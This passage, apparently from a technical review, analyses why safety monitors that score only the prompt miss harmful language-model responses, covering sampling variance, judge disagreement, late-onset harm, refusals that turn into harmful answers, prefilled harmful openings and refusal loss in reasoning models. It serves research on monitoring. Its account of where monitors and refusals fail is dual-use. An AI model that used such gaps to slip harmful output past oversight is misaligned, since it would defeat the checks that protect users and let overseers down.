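That text would then be part of the prompt. Claude reads it before starting a new response, and safety training has the most effect at the start of a response. A monitor that reads the prompt can also examine the text, but it is no longer guaranteed to be immune, because the attacker's words can now alter the hidden states it reads.

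Developers of open-weight models can't impose a similar restriction on people who run the models themselves, so they have to rely on training the models to refuse even after a harmful opening. FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why evaluators should measure compliance after such openings separately. Testing only direct requests would have given a compliance rate of 0.3% for a model that almost anyone with the necessary hardware could get to comply nearly every time.

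## Different outcomes from the same prompt

The same prompt can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer depending on the opening supplied for the response. The outcome can also vary by chance, because a model that samples its tokens may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, even with the same settings.

### What a perfect prompt score would miss

A prompt-only score is the same for all ten of those responses, so its within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5. A larger probe or more training data would not raise it.

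Suppose a researcher samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Each response has a 2% chance of being unsafe for 80 of the prompts and a 30% chance for the other 20. The expected number of unsafe responses is 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.30 = 76. The researcher then flags the 20 riskier prompts using the best possible prompt score, which equals each prompt's true risk.

- Recall is 60 of 76, or 79%.
- Precision is 60 of 200, or 30%.
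- The false positive rate is 140 of 924, or 15%.
- AUROC is about 0.82. When a score takes only two values, AUROC is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate.

No score based only on the prompt could exceed an AUROC of 0.82 on these responses, so that result doesn't mean the probe is mediocre. Typically, three of the ten responses to a flagged prompt are unsafe, and the score can't be used to identify which three.

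The same limit can be written in terms of variance. Let Y be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let r₀ be the risk given the prompt, as before. Then

Var(Y) = Var(r₀) + average of r₀(1 − r₀)

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between responses to the same prompt. In the example, 0.0702 = 0.0125 + 0.0577, so a prompt score can account for at most 18% of the variance. The other 82% arises during decoding. The second term equals Young's harm information summed over all token positions and averaged over the prompts.

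A prompt score can still estimate how often a model fails. The perfect score averages 7.6% over the 100 prompts, which equals the expected share of unsafe responses.

Repeated sampling could also show why SafeSwitch's compliance probe improved once the model had written three tokens. By sampling each prompt many times, a researcher can estimate its risk and calculate the highest AUROC that any score based on the prompt alone could reach. Any shortfall from that maximum is due to error in the probe, and the remaining gap between the maximum and 1 is due to chance.

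### How often the outcome changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common mixed outcomes are. Larsen tested four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, none of which used a jailbreak. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

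Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the same prompt received different labels for 32% of the prompts when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and for 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same responses. With Claude as the judge, the figure for the four models ranged from 18.4% to 27.7% and averaged 24.9%.

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average fell to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance gave 17.8%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from requests where people might disagree about what counts as harm.

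Some of the variation came from changing the temperature, so Larsen isolated the effect of chance by comparing the five seeds at each temperature separately. The average share of prompts with more than one label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some of the responses were too incoherent to be useful. The average compliance rate alone would not have shown that individual outcomes had become less predictable.

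The share of prompts with mixed outcomes also depends on how many times a researcher samples each prompt. In the worked example, about 24% of prompts would produce both safe and unsafe responses in five samples, and about 47% would in twenty, even though the underlying risks are the same. Such figures are only comparable between studies that draw the same number of samples per prompt.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 responses only 92.5% of the time. But the majority label is a poor standard for safety, and the share of harmful responses is more informative. In the worked example, the 20 riskier prompts produce most of the unsafe responses, yet nearly all of these prompts would have a safe majority.

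A simple classifier predicted which prompts would produce varying outcomes (AUROC 0.73), using only surface features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms. Requests with obviously harmful words tended to produce more consistent outcomes, which fits Karne's finding that models refuse blunt requests more reliably than softly worded ones.

### Disagreement between judges

Some labels change because of the judge. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, because discarding disputed responses also removes borderline answers that really did differ from the rest.

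A judge model that samples its verdicts can also label identical responses differently. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of word-for-word identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and to 3.61% of such pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings on a fixed set of responses from six models. For copyright requests, the share of responses judged harmful varied by as much as 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every wording, but some models in between changed order.

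### Harm that takes thousands of samples to appear

Twenty sampled responses will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, at a temperature of 1 and without jailbreaks.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
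|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge could make enough errors to produce this result. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful response. The Olmo result makes this explanation less likely. The same judge flagged a response for only 17.9% of requests, so its error rate on Olmo's safe responses can't have been much above one in 50,000, assuming that errors were independent and equally likely for every request. Errors could explain the figure for Llama-3.1-8B only if the judge made them far more often on Llama's responses.

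The choice of judge can have a large effect on the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. Depending on the judge, 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are equally safe when judged by their greedy responses, but their safety differs by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. An evaluator who checked a prompt-based ranking only against greedy responses would miss this difference.

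Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They alter the model's hidden states to make harmful responses more common, sample k responses from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1 ÷ k) × Σ hᵢ × p(yᵢ | x) ÷ q(yᵢ | x)

Here hᵢ is 1 if response yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of yᵢ under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write counts as 0.001 of a response. The method can estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In one variant, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model continues. This works well if the opening is what usually prevents harm.

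Such estimates could provide better training labels for prompt probes. A probe trained on greedy responses is trained to treat all refused prompts alike, even if one has a risk of 1 in 10 and another has a risk of 1 in 100,000. But these risks may be difficult to predict, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude.

### Refusals at high temperatures

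Howard and colleagues tested whether models still refuse prompts at high temperatures when they refuse them under greedy decoding. Seven models responded to 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts, first with greedy decoding and then ten times at each of three temperatures. The samplers excluded the least likely tokens, which kept most responses coherent even at a temperature of 2. Three judge models labeled refusals by majority vote.

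At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of responses to the refused prompts were still coherent refusals. The chance that at least one of ten samples would answer was much higher than the chance that a single sample would.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
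| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

These figures measure lost refusals, which are not always harmful. The models had refused some harmless questions, and an answer to a harmful request may contain nothing dangerous. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of responses at a temperature of 2 were harmful.

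Howard and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B to 91 harmful requests whose greedy responses opened with a refusal. At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. Nearly half of these still began with a different known refusal phrase.

Many of the other responses were probably refusals as well. In a larger set of harmful requests that the model had refused, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the share of responses with a standard refusal opening from 72.5% to 47.3%, but increased the share of coherent answers only from 4.3% to 6.2%. The higher temperature changed the wording of refusals much more often than it removed them, so a prompt can make a refusal very likely without determining how it will begin.

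When the model refused in different words, internal features associated with refusal were less active. Howard and colleagues describe this as a weakening of the refusal features. Alternatively, the features may partly track the standard phrases, in which case any change of wording would make them less active, however firm the refusal.

The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses the greedy response as a check:

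1. The system starts a greedy response and compares it with a list of known refusal openings after each token.
2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the system discards it and samples a new response from the prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text continues to match, the user gets the greedy refusal.

This raised the average share of refusals preserved at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts the model answers, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, and at least 98.1% of these prompts still got an ordinary high-temperature sample. Most of the remaining failures began with refusals that weren't on the list, such as ones that open by correcting the user.

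The method makes the second premise true for the prompts it catches, because it replaces a random outcome with the same refusal every time. It does not protect against harmful greedy responses, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless questions.

### Telling responses to the same prompt apart

When the same prompt leads to both safe and unsafe responses, only the tokens the model writes can distinguish them. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this on two public collections of responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, keeping only prompts with both kinds of response, or pairs with one of each. Predictions from the prompt alone fell to near chance, even where they had been strong on the full collection. Simple classifiers given only the responses reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.84.

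A monitor can therefore score well on an ordinary test set by recognising which prompts tend to draw unsafe responses, so its overall AUROC doesn't show whether it can judge the responses themselves.

Guan and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,250 responses by a Qwen3-4B model that reasons in writing before it answers. For 82 of the prompts, some responses were safe and others harmful. The monitors had to predict whether the final answer would be safe or harmful before the model wrote it. Some monitors read only the prompt, and others also read the text of the reasoning. A third group were probes on the hidden states of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, as it processed the prompt and reasoning.

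| What the monitor reads | Monitor | Overall AUROC | Within-prompt AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Prompt | Qwen3Guard | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Hidden states over the reasoning | Probe using the highest 16-token average | 0.696 | 0.597 |
| Hidden states over the reasoning | Probe using the average of all tokens | 0.640 | 0.611 |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.672 | 0.708 |
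| Prompt and reasoning text | Qwen3Guard | 0.649 | 0.798 |

The prompt-only monitors performed near chance even when comparing different prompts. A classifier built for prompts might have done better at this comparison, since the fine-tuned monitor was trained on prompts paired with responses.

The best probe had a slightly higher overall AUROC (0.696) than the text monitors, but the text monitors were clearly better at comparing responses to the same prompt. A monitor's overall AUROC can be lower than its within-prompt AUROC if it rates some prompts as riskier regardless of how the model responds, because this bias distorts comparisons between prompts but cancels out when the prompt is the same.

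The reasoning therefore contained evidence that the prompt did not, but too little for a monitor to detect harmful responses reliably. At the thresholds Guan and colleagues had set in advance, the best monitor caught only 26.5% of the harmful responses. The probes used another model's hidden states, so the test doesn't show how well a probe would work on the hidden states of the model that wrote the reasoning.

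### When the prompt fixes the response

Greedy decoding should remove the role of chance, which makes a perfect prompt score possible in principle.

Even when the prompt determines the outcome, a probe may be unable to predict it. A chess position and two fixed chess programs determine who will win, but playing the game may be the fastest way to find out. Similarly, a linear probe on the last prompt token uses only the result of the model's first step to predict the outcome of perhaps 300 more, and it must do so with a single weighted sum.

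For plain requests, the outcome is usually easy to predict from the prompt. The probes that Howard and colleagues trained on the last prompt token predicted greedy refusals almost perfectly. Prediction is likely to be harder when the two most probable first tokens are nearly tied, or when the harm depends on something the model works out as it writes. One way to find such cases would be to train probes of increasing size on the greedy outcomes of jailbreaks and ambiguous requests. If even the largest probe made errors that disappeared once a probe was given the first 20 response tokens, those outcomes would be hard to predict from the prompt even though the prompt determines them.

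Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. Larsen ran it five times on each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses every time for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the result. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can affect which one is chosen, and the responses diverge from there.

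Most of these differences didn't affect safety, but 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still received more than one label at temperature 0. For nine of the 81 prompts with mixed labels for Qwen 2.5 7B, all five responses were identical, so the judge had labeled the same text differently. Responses to the other 72 differed in wording, so whether the model refuses some requests may depend on rounding errors, even with greedy decoding, and no prompt score can account for those errors.

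## Harm that appears late in a response, and how often the prompt gave no sign of it

Many harmful responses look harmless for several sentences. Whether a response will be harmful can still be settled long before the harm is visible, so these responses don't necessarily contradict the third premise of the argument for scoring prompts, that what the opening settles holds for the rest. Most measurements record only where the harm becomes visible, and don't show whether the prompt gave any warning.

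### Drift and delayed harm

A response drifts if it could still have ended safely after its opening, but something the model wrote later made it harmful. The risk rₜ is well below 1 after the first sentence or two and rises afterwards. With delayed harm, the model is almost certain to comply from the start but takes a while to reach the harmful part. For example, a model that agrees to write a guide to a crime may begin with a title, an introduction and a list of contents, none of which would help anyone commit the crime.

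Researchers can use the rewriting test from *Blink of an eye* to tell the two cases apart, even when the finished text looks the same. If nearly every new ending is harmful, the harm was only delayed.

Safety can also decline over a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated hostile user kept pressing models that had refused, and the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the first turns to about 45% by the eleventh. A prompt-only monitor can handle this more easily than drift within a response, because it can score the whole conversation so far at each new turn.

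### Where the first harmful word appears

In *Kelp*, a paper about a streaming monitor, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the first harmful word in a harmful response usually came well after the opening. It was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of harmful responses. The researchers collected the responses from ten open models, using prompts from existing safety benchmarks and greedy decoding. They then used another language model, Kimi-K2, to find the first harmful word in each response.

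The monitor's training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless, and the measurement was meant to check that assumption. The result supports it but doesn't show that the other 98.75% of harmful responses were unforeseeable.

Li and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly because they were adversarial. On S-Eval, one of these benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 533 of 1,000 test prompts. Many of the prompts may have been recognisably harmful before the model wrote anything. Decoding was also greedy, so each prompt determined its response, and none of these failures could have emerged during decoding in the strong sense.

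Ten words is also very little text. A fully compliant answer can use that many just to repeat the question.

The accuracy of the positions is also uncertain. Kimi-K2 agreed with human labels 97% of the time when it judged whole WildGuard responses, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately it finds the exact word where harm begins.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), another paper on streaming monitors, reports a very different result. In its first training set, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, and only 2.2% had any safe text before the harm.

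The papers disagree partly because they define the onset differently. Lenin and colleagues use the first character of the passage that makes the response unsafe. If that passage is a set of instructions, several ordinary words may come before the first one that Kimi-K2 would label harmful. Lenin and colleagues also got their compliant harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately, while Li and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuned models.

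Two other monitoring projects define the onset differently. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, a judge assesses the response so far after each sentence is added. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that also takes into account what might come next.

| Source | Definition of the harm onset |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The first harmful word |
| Lenin and colleagues | The first character of the passage that makes the response unsafe |
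| *SingProbe Technical Report* | The start of the first sentence that makes the response so far unsafe |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | The first token at which most sampled continuations are unsafe and a judge also finds the text so far unsafe |

Human annotators can mark the onset too, as they did for 300 responses in *NExT-Guard* (2026), but they also need a definition.

The Qwen3Guard method comes closest to separating drift from delayed harm. It samples continuations to estimate rₜ, the risk that the finished response will be harmful. It also uses a judge to check whether the text so far is harmful, because in delayed harm a harmless piece of text can have mostly harmful continuations. The method records only the first token that meets both conditions, so it discards when harm became likely. If researchers recorded the first token that meets each condition, and sampled the continuations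 from the model that wrote the response, the gap between the two tokens would show how long harm stayed hidden after it became likely.

### Refusals followed by harm

A response that begins as a refusal and then turns harmful is stronger evidence against the third premise, because its opening wrongly suggests that it will be safe.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples about cyberattacks and found many such responses when they gave it 110 harmful requests from HarmBench. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal.

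| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Refusal opening followed by harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Of the 110 responses, 83 began with a refusal and then became harmful. A judge that read only the opening would have counted those 83 as safe.

This is far more than we would expect from ordinary text continuation. When Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings to base models, which had no safety training, at most 16.4% of the responses were harmful. The comparison is rough because the models and requests were different, but it suggests that harmful fine-tuning can make refusal openings less likely and also teach a model to abandon a refusal it has started.

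The prompts themselves would still have shown that the requests were harmful. In a related experiment, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful data until they complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. Probes on the last prompt token could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers. Because the researchers trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, this shows that the information was still present but not that the model still used it. A monitor that checked whether the request was harmful would have done much better here than one that predicted how the response would begin.

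Undamaged models also answer after a refusal phrase, though often the request is harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, at least three-quarters of them benign. A search for standard refusal phrases classed 32.8% of the responses as refusals, but two judge models agreed that a response was a refusal in only 20.9% of cases. Jordan attributes the gap to GPT-5 mini often opening with a refusal phrase and then answering.

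These figures mean that one or both judges did not count at least 36% of the responses with a refusal phrase as refusals ((32.8 − 20.9) ÷ 32.8). Some of these may have been partial answers, or cases where the judges disagreed. If the request is harmless, answering it after opening with a refusal is an improvement. The result is therefore evidence that a response can open with a refusal and still not refuse, but it doesn't show that harm often follows such an opening.

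Partial compliance is fairly common. Lenin and colleagues classed 7.0% of the responses in their first training set as a mixture of refusal and compliance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partially. Neither figure shows whether the refusal or the compliance came first.

In the training set from Lenin and colleagues, at most 0.65% of responses could have refused and then become harmful. Such a response must have safe text before the harm, and according to the onset data, only 3,122 of the 478,532 responses had safe text followed by harm. This limit may not apply to other models, because the researchers chose the models that wrote the responses to make the training set varied.

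### Disclaimers and long responses

A disclaimer is weaker evidence of drift than a refusal, because a model can add one even when it is going to comply. Li and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B. The response opened with a disclaimer that the exercise was hypothetical and meant for defence. It then discussed how to analyse a system's weaknesses, and finally described concrete steps for finding vulnerabilities and reaching customer data.

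The monitor scored the disclaimer between 0.24 and 0.48 and the final part above 0.9. This could mean that the risk rose as the model wrote, or only that the harm became easier to see. Having the model rewrite the response several times from the end of the disclaimer would help distinguish these explanations. If most of the new versions also contained attack steps, the disclaimer was just how this model began a harmful answer.

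Some developers deliberately fill their collections with responses that begin with a disclaimer or refusal and then turn harmful. In the second training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 51.2% of unsafe responses have a safe opening, compared with 2.2% in the first. Lenin and colleagues generated the safe and harmful parts separately so that they would know exactly where the harm began. The SingProbe benchmark also adds background information or disclaimers to the start of harmful responses. These examples are useful for testing whether a monitor reacts at the right moment, but not for estimating how often models drift into harm on their own.

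A higher rate of harm in longer responses doesn't by itself show that the harm appeared late. In *TrustLDM* (2026), the rate of harmful output from diffusion language models rose from about 1% at lengths of 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024, but these models don't write from left to right. In ordinary models, the rate could be higher in longer responses because compliant answers tend to be longer than refusals.

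### Toxic text from harmless prompts

A prompt filter can miss harm even when it appears early in a response. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had five language models continue the first half. They scored the text with Perspective API, an automated classifier for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and counted a score above 0.5 as toxic.

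Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The probability that at least one was toxic ranged across models from 44% to 60% for non-toxic prompts and from 82% to 90% for toxic prompts.

The large number of samples per prompt explains part of this. GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts was 48%, which is what 25 independent continuations would produce if each had a 2.6% chance of being toxic (1 − 0.974²⁵). The true average chance per continuation could be higher, because some prompts are riskier than others, and a prompt with several toxic continuations counts only once.

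Some of the prompts also contained clues that the classifier missed but a better one might have caught. Among the harmless-looking prompts that led every model to write toxic text, Gehman and colleagues noticed opening quotation marks and the beginnings of stock phrases, such as "full of". The classifier also misjudged some of the output, agreeing with the researchers on only 80% of a sample of 100 GPT-2 texts.

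The models in this study weren't trained to refuse or avoid harmful content, so the rates don't apply to current chat models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models mostly gave non-toxic responses to non-toxic prompts, and in some cases the probability of a toxic response was below 5%.

### Comparing the severity of prompts and responses

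Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), three Microsoft researchers, used human labels to study newer models in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. They compared 1,250 prompts with the models' responses, 289 from GPT-4 and 961 from GPT-5.1. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four categories of harm: sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The models had no system prompt, and content filtering was switched off.

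Annotators then labeled every prompt and every response separately as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of the four categories. Hu and colleagues used the highest label across categories as the overall severity. They counted a prompt or response as harmful if it was labeled above safe in any category.

The response was less severe than the prompt in 763 cases (61%), equally severe in 447 (36%) and more severe in 40 (3.2%). Of those 40 cases, called escalations, 32 started from a prompt labelled safe. In total, 141 responses were harmful.

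Hu and colleagues describe two ways this happened. In the first, the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested. One prompt was a single sentence identifying the thumbscrew as an early modern torture instrument. The response explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and the annotators labelled the response medium-severity violence.

In the other eight cases, the prompt was already harmful and the response was more severe. For example, a user described an interest in sexual restraint equipment, which the annotators labelled medium severity. The response gave detailed advice on using each item, including how to avoid injury, and they labelled it high. All eight responses stayed closely on the subject of the prompt.

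A prompt filter could catch the eight cases in which the prompt was already harmful, though it would underestimate how severe the response would be. A prompt that is itself safe contains nothing for the filter to flag.

### What a filter on the prompts would miss

Suppose a filter flags every prompt that the annotators labelled harmful and no others. Its results can be worked out from the counts.

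| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt flagged | 109 | 745 | 854 |
| Prompt not flagged | 32 | 364 | 396 |
| Total | 141 | 1,109 | 1,250 |

The filter flags the prompts behind 109 of the 141 harmful responses, a recall of 0.773, and misses 32. It flags 854 prompts in total, so its precision is only 0.128. It also flags 67% of the prompts that led to safe responses, so its AUROC is just 0.55.

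That AUROC is low even though the filter had the correct label for every prompt. Harmful prompts led to harmful responses 12.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% for safe prompts. The models refused or gave softened answers to so many harmful requests that the prompt's label poorly predicted whether the response would be harmful. A filter that used the severity of the prompt, rather than only whether it was harmful, might do somewhat better.

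The filter did much better on the more serious responses.

| Severity of response | Harmful responses | From prompts labelled safe | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 29 | 31% |
| Medium | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| High | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 32 missed responses, 29 had the lowest harmful severity, three had medium severity and none had high severity. The filter therefore missed 3 of the 46 medium- and high-severity responses, or 6.5%. Only seven responses had high severity, which is too few to establish that the filter would rarely miss one. A filter that missed 35% of high-severity responses would still have about a 5% chance of missing none out of seven.

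A filter designed for one category would miss more. For violence, 14 of the 33 harmful responses came from prompts labelled as having no violent content. The figures were 13 of 37 for hate, 6 of 18 for self-harm and 11 of 58 for sexual content. Hu and colleagues call this "drift from safe prompts", but the figures don't measure where in the response the harm appears.

### Whether the missed failures were unpredictable

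The labels describe the text of each prompt, not the model's hidden states. A prompt can be harmless in itself and still be likely to draw a harmful response. For example, someone who mentions a torture device to a chatbot might expect it to explain how the device works. A probe trained on response labels might also learn to predict this, and could flag some of the 32 prompts that the annotators had labelled safe.

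Hu and colleagues also analysed only one response to each prompt. Sampling many responses to the same 32 prompts would show whether the harm had been likely from the start. A better prompt score could catch a prompt that led to graphic detail in 95 of 100 responses, but if only five contained it, even a perfect score could not predict which ones.

The study also does not record where in each response the harm began. The median response was 221 tokens long, compared with 21 for the prompts, so harm could have appeared late. In the thumbscrew example, though, the description of injuries started in the third sentence. The 32 cases are therefore failures of a filter based on the prompt's text, and may or may not involve drift.

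It is also unclear how much harm some of these responses could do. An accurate description of a historical torture device is very different from instructions for hurting someone, and the advice about restraint equipment could have made its reader safer. The annotators applied a content policy that treats more detail as more severe, which is reasonable for deciding what a service should display but doesn't measure how dangerous a response is.

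### Results from six other models

Hu and colleagues can't release their own prompts, so they repeated the analysis on 600 public ones. They used all 450 prompts from XSTest, which include harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 150 from another benchmark, Do-Not-Answer. Six models answered every prompt, and GPT-5 replaced the human annotators. By its labels, roughly 315 of the prompts were safe. The last column below shows what a prompt filter would have missed, based on this estimate.

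| Model | Escalations | Safe prompts with harmful responses | Harmful prompts with harmful responses | Harmful responses missed by a prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 27.0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 8.3% | 14.0% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 6.3% | 17.2% | 29% |

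Escalations ranged from 3.5% to 9.7%, compared with 3.2% in the original study. Responses from gpt-oss-120b were harmful slightly more often when the prompt was safe than when it was harmful. As a model gets better at refusing, a prompt filter could miss a larger share of its harmful responses, even while their total number falls, because fewer of them come from requests the filter would recognise.

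The rates are much less reliable than those based on human labels. When Hu and colleagues tested the GPT-5 grader on their original responses, it wrongly applied 233 harm labels and correctly applied only about 70, counting each category separately. It missed another 76. Its precision was far higher on prompts (0.82) than on responses (0.23).

The 233 false alarms would have affected 19% of the 1,250 responses if each had fallen on a different one. The share is lower if some responses had several, but false alarms could still account for much of the 6.3% to 14.0% measured on safe prompts. Many of the grader's errors involved educational explanations or alarming words in harmless contexts, both of which are likely in answers to XSTest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent escalations were accurate historical or educational answers, and they treat the public results as a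 sign of direction rather than a measurement of prevalence.

### When most prompts are harmless

About 32% of the prompts in the original study were safe. In everyday use, the share is likely to be much higher, and this changes how much harm a prompt filter misses. If s is the share of prompts that are safe, a is the rate of harmful responses to them, and b is the rate for harmful prompts, then

share missed = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

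Suppose 99% of 100,000 prompts are safe, and harmful prompts lead to harmful responses 12.8% of the time, as in the study, but safe prompts do so only 0.1% of the time. The 1,000 harmful prompts produce 128 harmful responses, and the 99,000 safe ones produce 99. A filter that catches every harmful prompt would still miss 99 of the 227 harmful responses, or 44%, even though a safe prompt is 128 times less likely to lead to one.

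The answer depends heavily on the rate for safe prompts.

| Rate of harmful responses to safe prompts | Share missed if 90% of prompts are safe | Share missed if 99% are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1%, as in the study | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 41% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 7% |

The top row is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary use. The annotators wrote their safe prompts for a study of harmful content, so they were more likely to write about a torture device than to ask for a recipe. The filter's precision is 12.8% in every row because it depends only on how the model responds to harmful prompts.

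To find the real miss rate, a service would have to check responses to a random sample of prompts that its filter had passed. This is hard to automate when failures are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 responses would contain about ten harmful ones. If the GPT-5 grader made mistakes as often as it did on the original responses, it would raise about 1,900 false alarms across the four categories, and people would have to check the flagged responses to find the few that were harmful.

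## Refusals lost during reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, between two control markers before they answer. The answer therefore depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

This weakens the case for the second premise of the argument for scoring prompts, that the model's state at the end of the prompt settles whether it refuses. In an ordinary chat model, that state determines the probabilities of the answer's first word, which usually shows whether the model is refusing. In a reasoning model, it determines only the probabilities of the first word of the reasoning, and the answer may begin thousands of tokens later. That first word also reveals little about whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models and found that the vast majority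 began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

Shallow alignment could therefore fail at two points in a reasoning model's response: the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer. Researchers have found signs of problems at both.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a logistic regression probe on the last layer's hidden state to compute a refusal score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They trained the probe on the hidden state at the final token of a sequence containing the prompt, the model's reasoning and the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The refusal examples were AdvBench requests whose answers contained a phrase such as "I cannot" in the first 32 tokens. The other examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers. With 256 examples,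 the probe reached a validation accuracy of over 95%.

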